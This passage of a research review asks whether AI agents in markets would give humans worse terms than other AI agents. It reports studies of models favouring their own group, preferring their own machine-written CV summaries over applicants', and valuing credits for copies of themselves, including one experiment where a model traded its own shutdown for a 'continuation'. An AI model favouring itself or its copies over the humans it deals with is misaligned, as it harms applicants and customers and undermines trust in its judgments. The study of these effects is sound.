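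Another model by Popa-Wyatt and colleagues covers such in-between cases. Its tags vary by degree, as accents do, and players treat anyone with a similar enough tag as one of their own. Unequal outcomes were more likely when the two groups' tags stayed far apart. People who write with varying amounts of AI help would fill the gap between "human" and "machine", making a convention harder to sustain.

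Wang and colleagues found that agents' behaviour depends on whether they believe they are dealing with a human, so a false belief about a counterpart can affect what they do as much as a true one.

### Telling one model from another

A convention could also favour agents that run on a particular model, or copies of the same one. The simplest tag would be the name an agent gives, but an agent can give any name, so its counterpart would need a way to check it.

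In 2025, models were bad at identifying which model had written a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each read 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, and name the author of each from a list of the ten. They were right 10 to 11% of the time, which is about chance. With the longer texts, 98% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of them. Most models rarely or never named themselves. Some of their stated reasons suggest that they associated good writing with famous developers.

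Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, got a more favourable result with an easier task, in which models only had to name the family a text came from. Models recognised their own family better than others. They also identified 34% of models released before their training data ended, compared with 15% of newer ones, which suggests that they had learned other models' styles from examples in that data. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two earlier studies with mixed results. In one, models showed some ability to recognise their own text, but in the other they simply picked the answer they judged best.

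By late 2026, some models could recognise text written by the largest developers' models. Desai and colleagues collected stories and articles by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For the other eight companies, models were right at most 35% of the time. They usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, possibly because developers train some models on the output of others. A convention that favoured agents running on Claude might therefore extend to Kimi agents that had never claimed to be Claude.

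Recognising a copy takes a more specific signal than a developer's style, and *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) offers evidence that models carry one. It found that models reading a text were more certain about the next word when they had written the text themselves than when another model had, even if both models were playing a pirate or a scientist. A model may not be able to use this signal in a negotiation, though. The signal also would not distinguish one copy of the model from another, and two copies may work for principals with opposed interests.

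### Credentials that would fix the tags

Several groups are designing identity systems for AI agents, mainly so that somebody is responsible when an agent causes damage. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose one that would settle most of the uncertainty above. In the flour market, it could work like this:

1. The baker's agent has two linked cryptographic keys. It signs its messages with a private key and publishes the other in a shared registry, usually a blockchain, so that anyone can check the signature.
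2. Its identity record contains a hash of its model, a short code computed from the model that would be different for any other model.
3. The baker signs a delegation that states what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and when its authority ends.
4. The wholesaler's agent verifies the signatures and the delegation. The system also compares the buyer's behaviour with that of the declared model, in case somebody has swapped in another one.

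The proposal places humans and AI agents in two non-overlapping sets and checks them differently. Humans would keep using logins or identity documents, while agents would have to prove facts about their model. A person could no longer pass for an agent by imitating its style, and an agent could not credibly claim to be another model. Two agents could tell from matching hashes in their records that they were copies, which they could hardly establish from text alone.

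Proof-of-personhood schemes let people prove that they are living humans, for example through a biometric check, ideally without revealing who they are. Such a proof would stop an agent from posing as a person. People could still hide that they are human, unless sellers began to demand either a personhood proof or an agent credential from every buyer.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Hager and colleagues cite, also encourages clearer tags by requiring developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

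Such credentials were far from universal among AI agents by late 2026. Ramil and colleagues wrote in October that current identity systems could not verifiably tell AI agents from humans, and their own system was a proposal. It uses a kind of identifier that the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, had already standardised. Cloud companies could already identify software with a standard called SPIFFE, but it certifies which machine or program is running, not which AI model.

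An accountability system doesn't have to separate humans from agents. Ramil and colleagues describe an earlier design, by Huang and colleagues, that puts both in a single class and distinguishes them only by trust scores. They object that open markets need different checks for humans and agents, because one person could otherwise flood a market with cloned agents under different names. Separate checks would help prevent this, but strictly separating humans from agents would also give a class convention the reliable marker it needs. Bright and colleagues warn of a similar side effect in education. If employers could look up a childhood test score that nobody could retake, and wealthy parents could buy the schooling that raises it, the score could take over the role of race.

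### Who cannot shed the tag "human"

Even with credentials, some humans could leave the disadvantaged class by using an AI agent. A baker who deals through a capable agent, for example, would have a genuine agent credential. People who cannot afford such an agent, do not trust one or do not know how to use one would not have this option. Some deals would also reveal the person behind the agent, because a bank or landlord will usually want to know who is going to repay the loan or live in the flat.

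In the simulations by Popa-Wyatt and colleagues, every weak player can change tags. If only some people could, the class division might shift instead of disappearing. People with agents would join the favoured class, and everyone in that class, including their agents, could learn to claim more from the people without agents. That group would also be smaller, which is often a disadvantage in bargaining models. Its members could therefore end up worse off than before.

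People who sell physical work in person cannot hide that they are human as long as machines cannot do the job. A cleaner, courier or carer can send an AI agent to negotiate the pay, but the buyer still knows that a human will turn up. "Human" is then not strictly a tag, since it bears on the deal, and no machine gets better terms for the same work. But the buyer's agent may still have learned that people who sell this kind of work accept 3 out of 10, and negotiating through an AI agent cannot change that. To get more, the worker would need another buyer, or enough other workers who also refused to accept 3.

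## Whether AI agents favour their own group when labels are visible

An AI agent may recognise its counterpart's group and still treat everyone alike, so the risk also depends on whether the label affects what the agent does. Psychologists study the simplest case in people with the minimal-group experiment, in which a researcher sorts strangers into two meaningless groups and asks each person to divide rewards between two others, one from each group. People tend to give more to the member of their own group, though they gain nothing by it and know nothing else about either person.

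### Dividing points between two others

Wang and colleagues gave this task to 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent picked one of 13 columns in a table, which determined how many points two others received, and got no points itself. In one table, column 1 gave the first recipient 18 points and the second 6, column 7 gave them 12 each, and column 13 gave the first 7 and the second 18. When the recipients came from different groups, the member of the agent's own group was always listed first, so a low column number meant favouritism.

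When both groups consisted of AI agents, the average choice in this table was column 4.2 when the recipients came from different groups and about 6.9 when they came from the same group. The agents favoured their own group less when doing so took more points from the other group. The average was 2.8 in a table where the other group lost one point for every two their own group gained, and 4.7 where it lost four.

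The favouritism disappeared when the researchers described the other group as human. Averages for mixed pairs were then between 6.7 and 7.0 in all three tables. It returned when the researchers manipulated the agents into doubting that the others were human. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, but applies it only while it believes it is dealing with a human.

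The experiment doesn't show how often such doubts would arise without manipulation. It also involved no real people, and the prompts told the agents that they were pupils at a boarding school. One agent explained that it wanted to support its classmate, a reason that fits the role of a pupil better than a task such as buying flour.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* reports a similar exemption for humans, but on a different task. Twelve open models answered questions after seeing seven peers agree on a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no label, 6.9% when the peers were models from another family and 4.2% when the peers belonged to an arbitrary other group. The rate was 11.8% with human peers, not reliably different from the rate with unlabelled peers, and 17.4% with AI peers. The models may have learned to defer to people, or they may have assumed that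 unlabelled peers were human. Most of the group effects disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering.

### Who receives the compliments

*Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each simulation had 20 agents running on the same model, ten with the made-up label Kappa and ten with the label Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and could compliment it, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip, criticise or offer an alliance. Each model ran 20 times, with different random seeds, in each of three conditions: hidden labels, visible labels, and visible labels with a limit on generous actions.

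All six models favoured their own group when labels were visible, and none did when labels were hidden. Most of them more often complimented members of their own group and gave outsiders a neutral response. For example, a Qwen3 agent with the personality "diplomatic and fair" only greeted a Tilon agent and then complimented a fellow Kappa agent, although it trusted both equally.

The table shows the largest difference Lee reports, in percentage points, between how often agents used an action on their own group and how often they used it on the other group. It also shows how much more they trusted their own group at the end, with trust measured from 0 to 1.

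| Model | Action gap, labels visible | Action gap, scarcity | Trust gap, labels visible | Trust gap, scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 30.1 | 16.3 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 13.8 | 13.5 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 13.7 | 6.2 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 11.4 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9 | 5.3 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6.3 | 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

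Lee's abstract gives a range of 5 to 16 percentage points for all six models, while the main text gives 6 to 30 when labels are visible. The abstract's range probably comes from the scarcity condition, where it fits every model except OLMo.

The trust gaps depend heavily on the rules of the simulation. A compliment raises both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, and a neutral response leaves it unchanged. The scores add up over the run, and each agent sees its own scores before it acts, so a small difference in treatment grows into a larger difference in trust, whichever model makes the choices. When Lee ran the rules without a language model, a ten-point difference in compliments produced a trust gap of 0.12. Lee therefore warns against applying the trust figures directly to real deployments.

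The gap was still growing at turn 500, and Lee expects longer runs to widen it. But the rules suggest that it would eventually close. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so any two meet only two or three times in 500 turns. Trust cannot exceed 1, and the agents rarely did anything that lowers it, so in a long enough run, trust within and between the groups would approach that maximum.

Scarcity did not increase the bias, although one theory in psychology is that competition for resources makes groups more hostile. Under scarcity, an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in ten of its own turns. In all six models, the average trust gap was smaller with this limit than without it. The limit itself may explain part of the drop. The simulation turned any further generous action into a neutral one, so agents had fewer generous actions to distribute unevenly.

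The agents showed favouritism in whom they complimented or cooperated with, which was hard to see in a simple count of actions. For Llama, no action's share of the total changed by more than 0.6 percentage points when labels became visible. Other models changed their mix of actions by up to 10 points, but none of them criticised or gossiped more. Similarly, an auditor who only counted the discounts that a wholesaler's agent gave might find nothing unusual, even if nearly all of them went to one class of buyer.

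Each group had ten members and favoured its own. Neither lost out as a whole, so the result was not a class convention.

Bias in individual agents can also change how a population is organised. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents that exchange opinions and learn to trust those who agree with them. Biased agents treat a message from their own class as closer to their own opinion than it is, and a message from the other class as further from it. When the bias was weak or rare, the population split into two camps unrelated to class. When it was stronger and more common, the camps matched the classes. When it was very strong, trust followed class whatever the agents' opinions were. The agents follow a mathematical learning rule, although a language model's changes of opinion and trust roughly matched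 that rule in two tests. The simulation does not include prices or bargaining.

### Labels in the prompt and imitation of human text

Lee tested whether the experiment itself created the bias by drawing attention to the labels. In the main experiment, an agent saw up to 21 group labels per turn. In another version, it saw only two, its own and its counterpart's, and between 34% and 80% of the trust bias remained, depending on the model.

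The agents might also have favoured their own group because the experiment seemed to call for it. To test this, Lee told them outright that group cohesion could bring an advantage, which should have increased the bias if this explanation were right. Instead, the bias almost disappeared in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, because these models now complimented nearly everyone. Still, a label is easy to notice in a prompt that contains little else. In a real sale, it would stand out less among details such as the price, quantity and delivery date.

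The bias could also come from imitating human writing. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2023), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 56 models complete sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". On average, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". In human text from the web, the corresponding figures were 68% and 69%.

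Hu and colleagues then trained some of the models further on tweets by American partisans, and the figures rose to 361% and 550%. When they removed positive "We are" sentences and negative "They are" sentences from the tweets, the bias in a small GPT-2 model fell to about its original level or lower. Training data therefore strongly affects this bias, which developers can reduce.

Models trained to follow instructions were less negative about "them" than comparable models without this training, but not reliably less positive about "us". This fits Lee's results, in which instruction-trained agents withheld compliments from outsiders but rarely attacked them. Lee's records also contain signs of imitation. One Qwen3 agent stayed neutral on the grounds that it and its counterpart came from "rival groups", although the prompt hadn't mentioned rivalry.

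A baker who gets a worse offer because an agent favours its own group is harmed equally whether or not the agent learned the habit from human text. But if a model recognised a textbook psychology experiment and reproduced the textbook result, the experiment would be a poor guide to how the model behaves in real deals. Testing for this requires situations in which the agent's experience would lead it to act differently from the textbook result.

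### What happens when generosity has a cost

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran such tests on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, several of them from 2026. Eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. In one version, all ten points went to the two recipients, as in earlier minimal-group experiments on language models. In the other, the agent could keep some for itself. Chen also had agents make the same choices without any history, to isolate the effect of the label.

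The table shows results for five of the models. Each figure is the points given to the agent's own side minus the points given to the other side, except in the middle column. That column shows how much the ten rounds added to the difference. For the last two columns, Chen wrote the history, hid the labels and let the agents keep points.

| Model | Label alone, free | Label alone, costly | Added by ten rounds, costly | After seeing each group favour itself | After seeing own group favour the other |
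|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

Among the OpenAI models that showed a clear label effect when they could not keep points, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 once they could. Chen concludes that the large effects in earlier work come mostly from tasks in which agents lose nothing by giving. However, part of the drop occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to give. In one version of the task, GPT-4.1 mini kept about four points and split the other six roughly 4.3 to 1.7 in favour of its own side, a difference of 2.6 points, which is still large.

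When giving points meant keeping fewer, a history of play affected favouritism more than the label did. Ten rounds of play added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the favouritism extended to strangers with the same label. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because agents with a history kept fewer points and so had more to give.

The histories Chen wrote give clearer evidence of the cause. After seeing everyone share equally, agents showed little or no favouritism. After seeing their own group favour the other one, all 18 models did the same, which a model only reproducing the textbook result would not do. Chen concludes that agents copy what they have seen their group do and have no fixed loyalty to it.

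This makes a class convention somewhat more plausible, because an unequal pattern could spread to agents that would not have started it. GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies when agents created their own history, but it favoured one group after reading a history in which others had done so. A model that looks fair in isolation could therefore start to show favouritism in a market where it is already common. Opus 5.5 mostly did not copy favouritism, though it did copy generosity towards the other group. Chen did not test the most capable Claude model.

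Copying a habit is not yet a bargaining convention, however, because the recipients in this task could not refuse what they got.

Agents that know an individual's record can also judge the individual by that record rather than by group. When a member of their own group had been stingy towards them and an outsider had been generous, 11 of the OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured the member of their own group. A human baker with a good record might therefore escape a bad reputation attached to humans in general, if the agent knew the record and ran on a capable model.

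The bare label had almost no effect on three of the newest models Chen tested, which gives some support to the objection that the evidence comes from small or dated models. But the label effect does not decline steadily as models get larger or newer. In the free version, it was larger in GPT-5.6 Terra than in the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* likewise found that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. The wording of the task also matters. Rewriting it as plain prose removed the effect of history in GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted under every wording in nine stronger models.

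Chen's costly task only partly answers the objection that nothing real was at stake, because the points were numbers in a prompt and could buy nothing. More fundamentally, researchers can pay human subjects, but it is unclear what, if anything, a language model wants, as Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*.

### Copies and other models as counterparts

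In Perrault and Wilder's fictional environment, each model paid 10 credits a round to keep running and faced permanent shutdown if its balance fell below zero. It chose between options that gave different amounts to itself and to another model. The researchers varied how they described the other model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as highly as its own if that model was described as its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals. Otherwise it valued them less. It often accepted its own shutdown so that a continuation could receive 10,000 extra credits, but almost never did so for a fork. The two descriptions differed only in that word, and both meant a model that had inherited the whole conversation so far. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved much like Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 valued almost every other model's credits the same as its own, even when the other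 model had different parameters.

When the researchers told Fable that many repetitions of the evaluation would measure a model's average earnings, it became more selective, valuing credits for its own copies more highly than credits for others. Sol and GLM mostly became more selfish in that condition. Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' behaviour changes easily with the framing, so the results may not carry over to other settings.

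Cooperation with similar models can also come from self-interest. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each model how similar its counterpart was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%, and they had switched completely by a similarity of between 60% and 80%.

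A simple calculation can justify this. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. A model might treat a similarity of *b* as the probability that its counterpart makes the same choice, and assume that the counterpart otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 2*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when *b* is above one half. The models' written reasoning mostly followed this self-interested logic and seldom mentioned the welfare of both players.

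Not every model accepted the argument. GPT-5.4 mini always defected because it treated its counterpart's choice as beyond its influence. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, and was lower at higher similarity levels. GPT-4o chose almost at random at every similarity level.

Agents don't need to be copies of each other to cooperate on the basis of similarity. When Kundu and colleagues asked models to judge how similar they were to others, the scores were generally high, even where the models' answers differed widely. Some models also cooperated based on a score that came from random coin tosses. Kundu and colleagues also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who found that cooperation depends on whether an agent expects its counterpart to reason the same way, not on whether the two share a model. AI agents might therefore cooperate across model families while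 excluding humans, but only if they regarded humans as less similar. These experiments had no human counterparts, so they didn't test this.

Similar models may work together better even if nobody mentions their similarity. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that models cooperate better when their internal representations are alike. In one of its games, a player guesses a word from a partner's hint, and similar models may succeed simply because they understand each other's hints more easily. Human buyers could miss out on deals for the same reason, without any favouritism.

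More cooperation between similar agents would not necessarily mean better prices. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that models' average demands in bargaining ranged from 32% to 51% of the total, regardless of how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma.

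## Whether AI systems give humans worse terms than other AI systems

An AI agent could put humans at a disadvantage without identifying them as human. If it prefers machine-written text, people who write their own advertisements and job applications will lose out to people who have a machine write them. A class convention requires the agent to identify its counterpart as human and offer worse terms for that reason. The strongest evidence that AI systems disfavour humans concerns writing. Experiments in which the model can identify the humans have mixed results, and in several the model favours humans.

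### Advertisements, abstracts and film summaries

The shopping experiment by Laurito and colleagues covered 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a human-written description, and five language models each wrote another. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. For products, they got a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers, they got everything except the abstract, and for films, only the title and year. The same models then acted as buyers and chose between the human description and a machine-written one of the same item.

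Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same choices blind. Laurito and colleagues assume that people would also respond to any real sign of quality, so they count as bias only the amount by which models chose machine-written text more often than these human judges did. The table shows how often each group chose the machine-written text.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
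|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The result is clear for products, where people mostly preferred the human-written advertisement and models mostly preferred the AI-written one. It is weaker for papers, and it disappears for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the AI version.

Six judges per type of item is a small sample, and they could also say that they had no preference. According to an earlier version of the study by Laurito and colleagues, people chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions 94 times and the human-written ones 185 times, and were undecided 42 times. Leaving out the undecided answers raises the share of choices for GPT-3.5's descriptions from 29% to 34%, still only about half the models' 66%. The same correction matters more for papers, because the gap there is smaller.

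The order of the two texts also had a large effect. Models saw each pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed the data and found that in the typical run with a record of the order, a model picked the same position both times for 40% of the items. This habit pulls the results towards 50% and probably hides part of the preference.

Żatuchin re-analysed the data mainly to test whether models prefer their own writing or machine writing in general. After accounting for how attractive each model's text was to every buyer and how much each buyer leaned towards machine text, Żatuchin found that models favoured their own text by an average of 1.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6, so the effect could be zero. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point effect. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions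 over the human ones, in 77% to 95% of cases. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

These data suggest that models favour anyone with machine-written text, and give no sign that a model favours copies of itself. Later studies that Żatuchin reviews had mixed results on that point. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested 20 models as judges of equally good answers, and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them. Awuni and colleagues found that judges raised the scores of other models in their own family by 3 to 8 points.

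### Job applications and career advice

In hiring, the same preference could lose an applicant an interview. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang took 2,245 CVs that people had written before chatbots became common. Nine language models each wrote a new opening summary for every CV, leaving the rest unchanged. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and picked the one it rated stronger.

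Most models nearly always picked their own summaries over the person's. Some of that preference may have been because the models' summaries were better, so Xu and colleagues adjusted for features such as length, vocabulary and tone, and for how well the summary matched the rest of the CV. After the adjustment, the larger models still picked their own text more often than the person's, by 67 to 82 percentage points. The gap of 82 points was for GPT-4o, which would choose its own text about 91 times in 100. The smallest models showed much less self-preference or none.

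Statistical adjustment can only cover what the researchers measured, so they also asked people to compare summaries, with three judges for each pairing of writers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept choosing their own summaries even where the judges preferred the applicant's. This is a more direct answer to the objection that machines just write better, though three judges is a small number.

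An applicant could get much of the advantage by having a model polish their own summary rather than write a new one. The adjusted self-preference for polished summaries was still 47% to 69% in the larger models. The applicant would not always need to use the employer's model, either. Differences between models were smaller and less consistent, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

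Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four of ten CVs. The CVs came from five candidates, each of whom appeared once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by that model. Xu and colleagues report that candidates who used the model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting and the smallest in farming and the car trade. However, their chart plots the AI share minus the human share. If the figures are differences between shares of the shortlist, a gap of 60 percentage points means that CVs with AI-written summaries took 80% of the places, four times as many as the others.

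The simulation probably overstates the effect on a real applicant. Its pool contained two versions of every candidate, differing only in the summary, so a model selecting four different people had to choose between versions on the summary alone. Real candidates also differ in experience and education, so the writing has less influence on who is chosen. The main comparisons also had models pick the better presentation in general, not for a particular job.

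Employers can weaken the preference. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, which reduced self-preference from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3 but only from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o. They also had each large model vote together with two very small ones, which reduced self-preference to between 23% and 30%. This works partly because the small models had little preference between these texts, so the panel may also become worse at recognising a better summary.

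Models can also favour AI as a subject. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for five recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. When the models estimated salaries from real job records, changing only the job title from an ordinary one to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%. The AI jobs in the matched records paid only 2.7% more.

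If an employer relied on the inflated estimate, a human with "machine learning" in their job title would benefit, not an AI system. Such advice could steer people's money and careers towards the AI industry, but it gives no reason to expect a wholesaler's agent to charge a human baker more than an AI buyer.

### When a taste for machine prose amounts to discrimination

Suppose a bakery's purchasing agent is choosing between two mills that sell the same flour at the same price. One mill's owner wrote the listing by hand, and the other mill used a chatbot. If the agent prefers machine prose, the owner loses the sale, but could probably have won it by running the listing through a chatbot first. Under a class convention against humans, rewriting the listing would not help, because the agent would offer the owner worse terms as long as it could identify the owner as human.

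Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that the shopping experiment never told the models who had written a text, so the bias may not come from recognising an AI author. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, accept that the models may simply be reacting to "stylistic regularities" in machine writing. They argue that this is still a mistake, because the style of an advertisement is poor evidence about the product, and that the effect on humans is just as bad.

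A preference for machine text has the same effect as a convention that gives humans less only if the market meets three conditions. People must mostly write their own text while the AI agents competing with them mostly use machine text, people must be unable to easily switch to machine text, and the choosing agent must decide who gets the deal. Under these conditions, the mill owner has to cut the price to win a sale.

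Nobody in this work measured how large that price cut would be. The two descriptions in each of Laurito and colleagues' pairs referred to the same item, so the models lost nothing by following their preference. A model that chooses the machine-written description 89% of the time when nothing else differs might switch to the human-written one for a discount of one penny, or only for a discount of ten pounds. A one-penny discount would hardly matter to a mill owner, but a ten-pound discount could put one out of business.

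People can avoid the bias by paying for access to a good enough model, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". Those who pay it are also worse off, because they are paying to escape somebody else's error. In a more speculative scenario, only AI agents and the companies that own them can use the best models. People could not buy access, and AI agents might gradually trade more with each other.

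A preference among AI agents for machine-written text could also become a class convention. If people who write their own listings can sell only at a discount, they will come to expect one, and purchasing agents that keep records will learn that human sellers accept less. The low price would then depend on what each side expects of the other, so it could persist even if developers removed the original preference. In Weisbuch's simulations, learning strengthened an initial bias of this kind, but no experiment has tracked this process in AI agents.

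### What happens when the model knows who is human

Authorship labels can reverse the preference. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took thirty passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Thirteen language models and 556 people then chose the passage that better matched the intended style, with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

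| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models choosing GPT-4's text | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| People choosing GPT-4's text | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

The models had no overall preference between the texts themselves, but they were much more likely to choose a passage when it was labeled as human-written. Swapping the correct labels shifted the models' choices by 34 points, compared with 14 for people. Queneau's fame might explain part of the bias, but its size was similar when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when they described the AI as award-winning. The bias also appeared in a larger test where 14 models judged one another's text.

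Literature is an unusually favourable case for humans, because many readers value a novel partly for having a human author. Few people care who wrote the description of a sack of flour, and models trained on human text may have learned the same difference in attitude. Still, the result shows that a model can prefer machine prose without being biased against writers it knows are human.

It is also hard to forecast from the older experiments. Laurito and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 are far better at recognising machine-written text. If models prefer such text because they recognise it, that preference may have grown. But if recognising the text has the same effect as seeing it labelled "AI-authored", newer models may rate it lower instead.

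A model's statements about humans are also a poor guide to whom it relies on. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to rate from 1 to 100 how much they trusted a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Describing the algorithm as an "LLM agent" lowered trust in it further.

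The models behaved differently when they had to bet. Bo and colleagues showed them ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two for the next case. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the better predictor in half the trials, so an unbiased model would have bet on each about equally often. When predicting whether an offender would reoffend, the models chose the algorithm about 70% of the time. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and otherwise expressed no preference.

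This is evidence of a bias against anyone known to be human, and human experts would lose work because of it. But the main results come from models available in mid-2024, and smaller models were more prone to the mistake than larger ones. The "algorithm" was also a prediction tool, not a party to a deal, so an agent that prefers it to a human forecaster might still charge humans and machines the same price.

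### Offers in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is closer to setting the terms of a deal. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. Human proposers usually offer 40% to 50% of the sum, and human responders often reject offers they consider unfair.

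In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play with $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. In some prompts the model played for itself, and in others it advised a person on what to offer. The responder was either an AI model or a person. They ran each combination 50 times, and the model had no memory of earlier runs.

A regression separates the effect of a human responder from the effects of the stakes and the model's role. In the table, "extra for a human" is how many percentage points more a model offered when the responder was a person instead of an AI. Each figure for advising a person is the sum of two of the paper's coefficients. The last column shows how much more the model, as responder, required to accept an offer from a human than from an AI.

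| Model | Average offer | Extra for a human, overall | Playing for itself | Advising a person | Extra required from a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | +27.2 | +20.0 | +36.6 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | +12.9 | +32.5 | +1.4 | +12.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +6.8 | +10.7 | +2.8 | +0.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +6.6 | +15.0 | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −1.8 | −21.7 | +14.8 | −14.9 |
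| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −23.6 | −7.5 | −39.7 | −2.8 |

Overall, four of the six models offered humans more than they offered other AI models. The larger Llama treated the two almost equally, and its difference of −1.8 is within the range of chance. Only Gemma offered humans clearly less. These results are hard to reconcile with a general tendency of language models to give humans worse terms. They fit Wang and colleagues' experiment, where favouritism among agents disappeared when the other group was human.

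The results are less reassuring when the model advises a person, which is closer to what a wholesaler's agent does. In this role, three of the four generous models offered humans hardly any more than they offered an AI. The prompts also described the other party as either "someone else" or an artificial intelligence model, without using the word "human", so the comparison is between an AI and an unlabelled stranger.

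Gemma also behaved oddly in ways the averages don't show. In the regression that allows for different stakes in each role, it advised people to offer almost nothing to anybody when $10 was at stake, but at $10,000 it recommended offering an AI about 86% and a person about 7%. No sensible negotiator would give away 86% of the money to avoid a rejection, so this looks more like a quirk of one model than an expectation about what humans will accept. When the larger Llama played for itself, it offered humans about 22 percentage points less than it offered an AI, but still offered them well over half.

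A wholesaler's agent may also decide whether an offer is good enough. In this role, the smallest Llama was the clearest case of a model treating humans more harshly. When it played for itself, it insisted on about half from a person but accepted far less from another AI. DeepSeek also required somewhat more from humans, although it offered them more when it was the proposer, so a model that is generous to humans in one role is not necessarily generous in the other.

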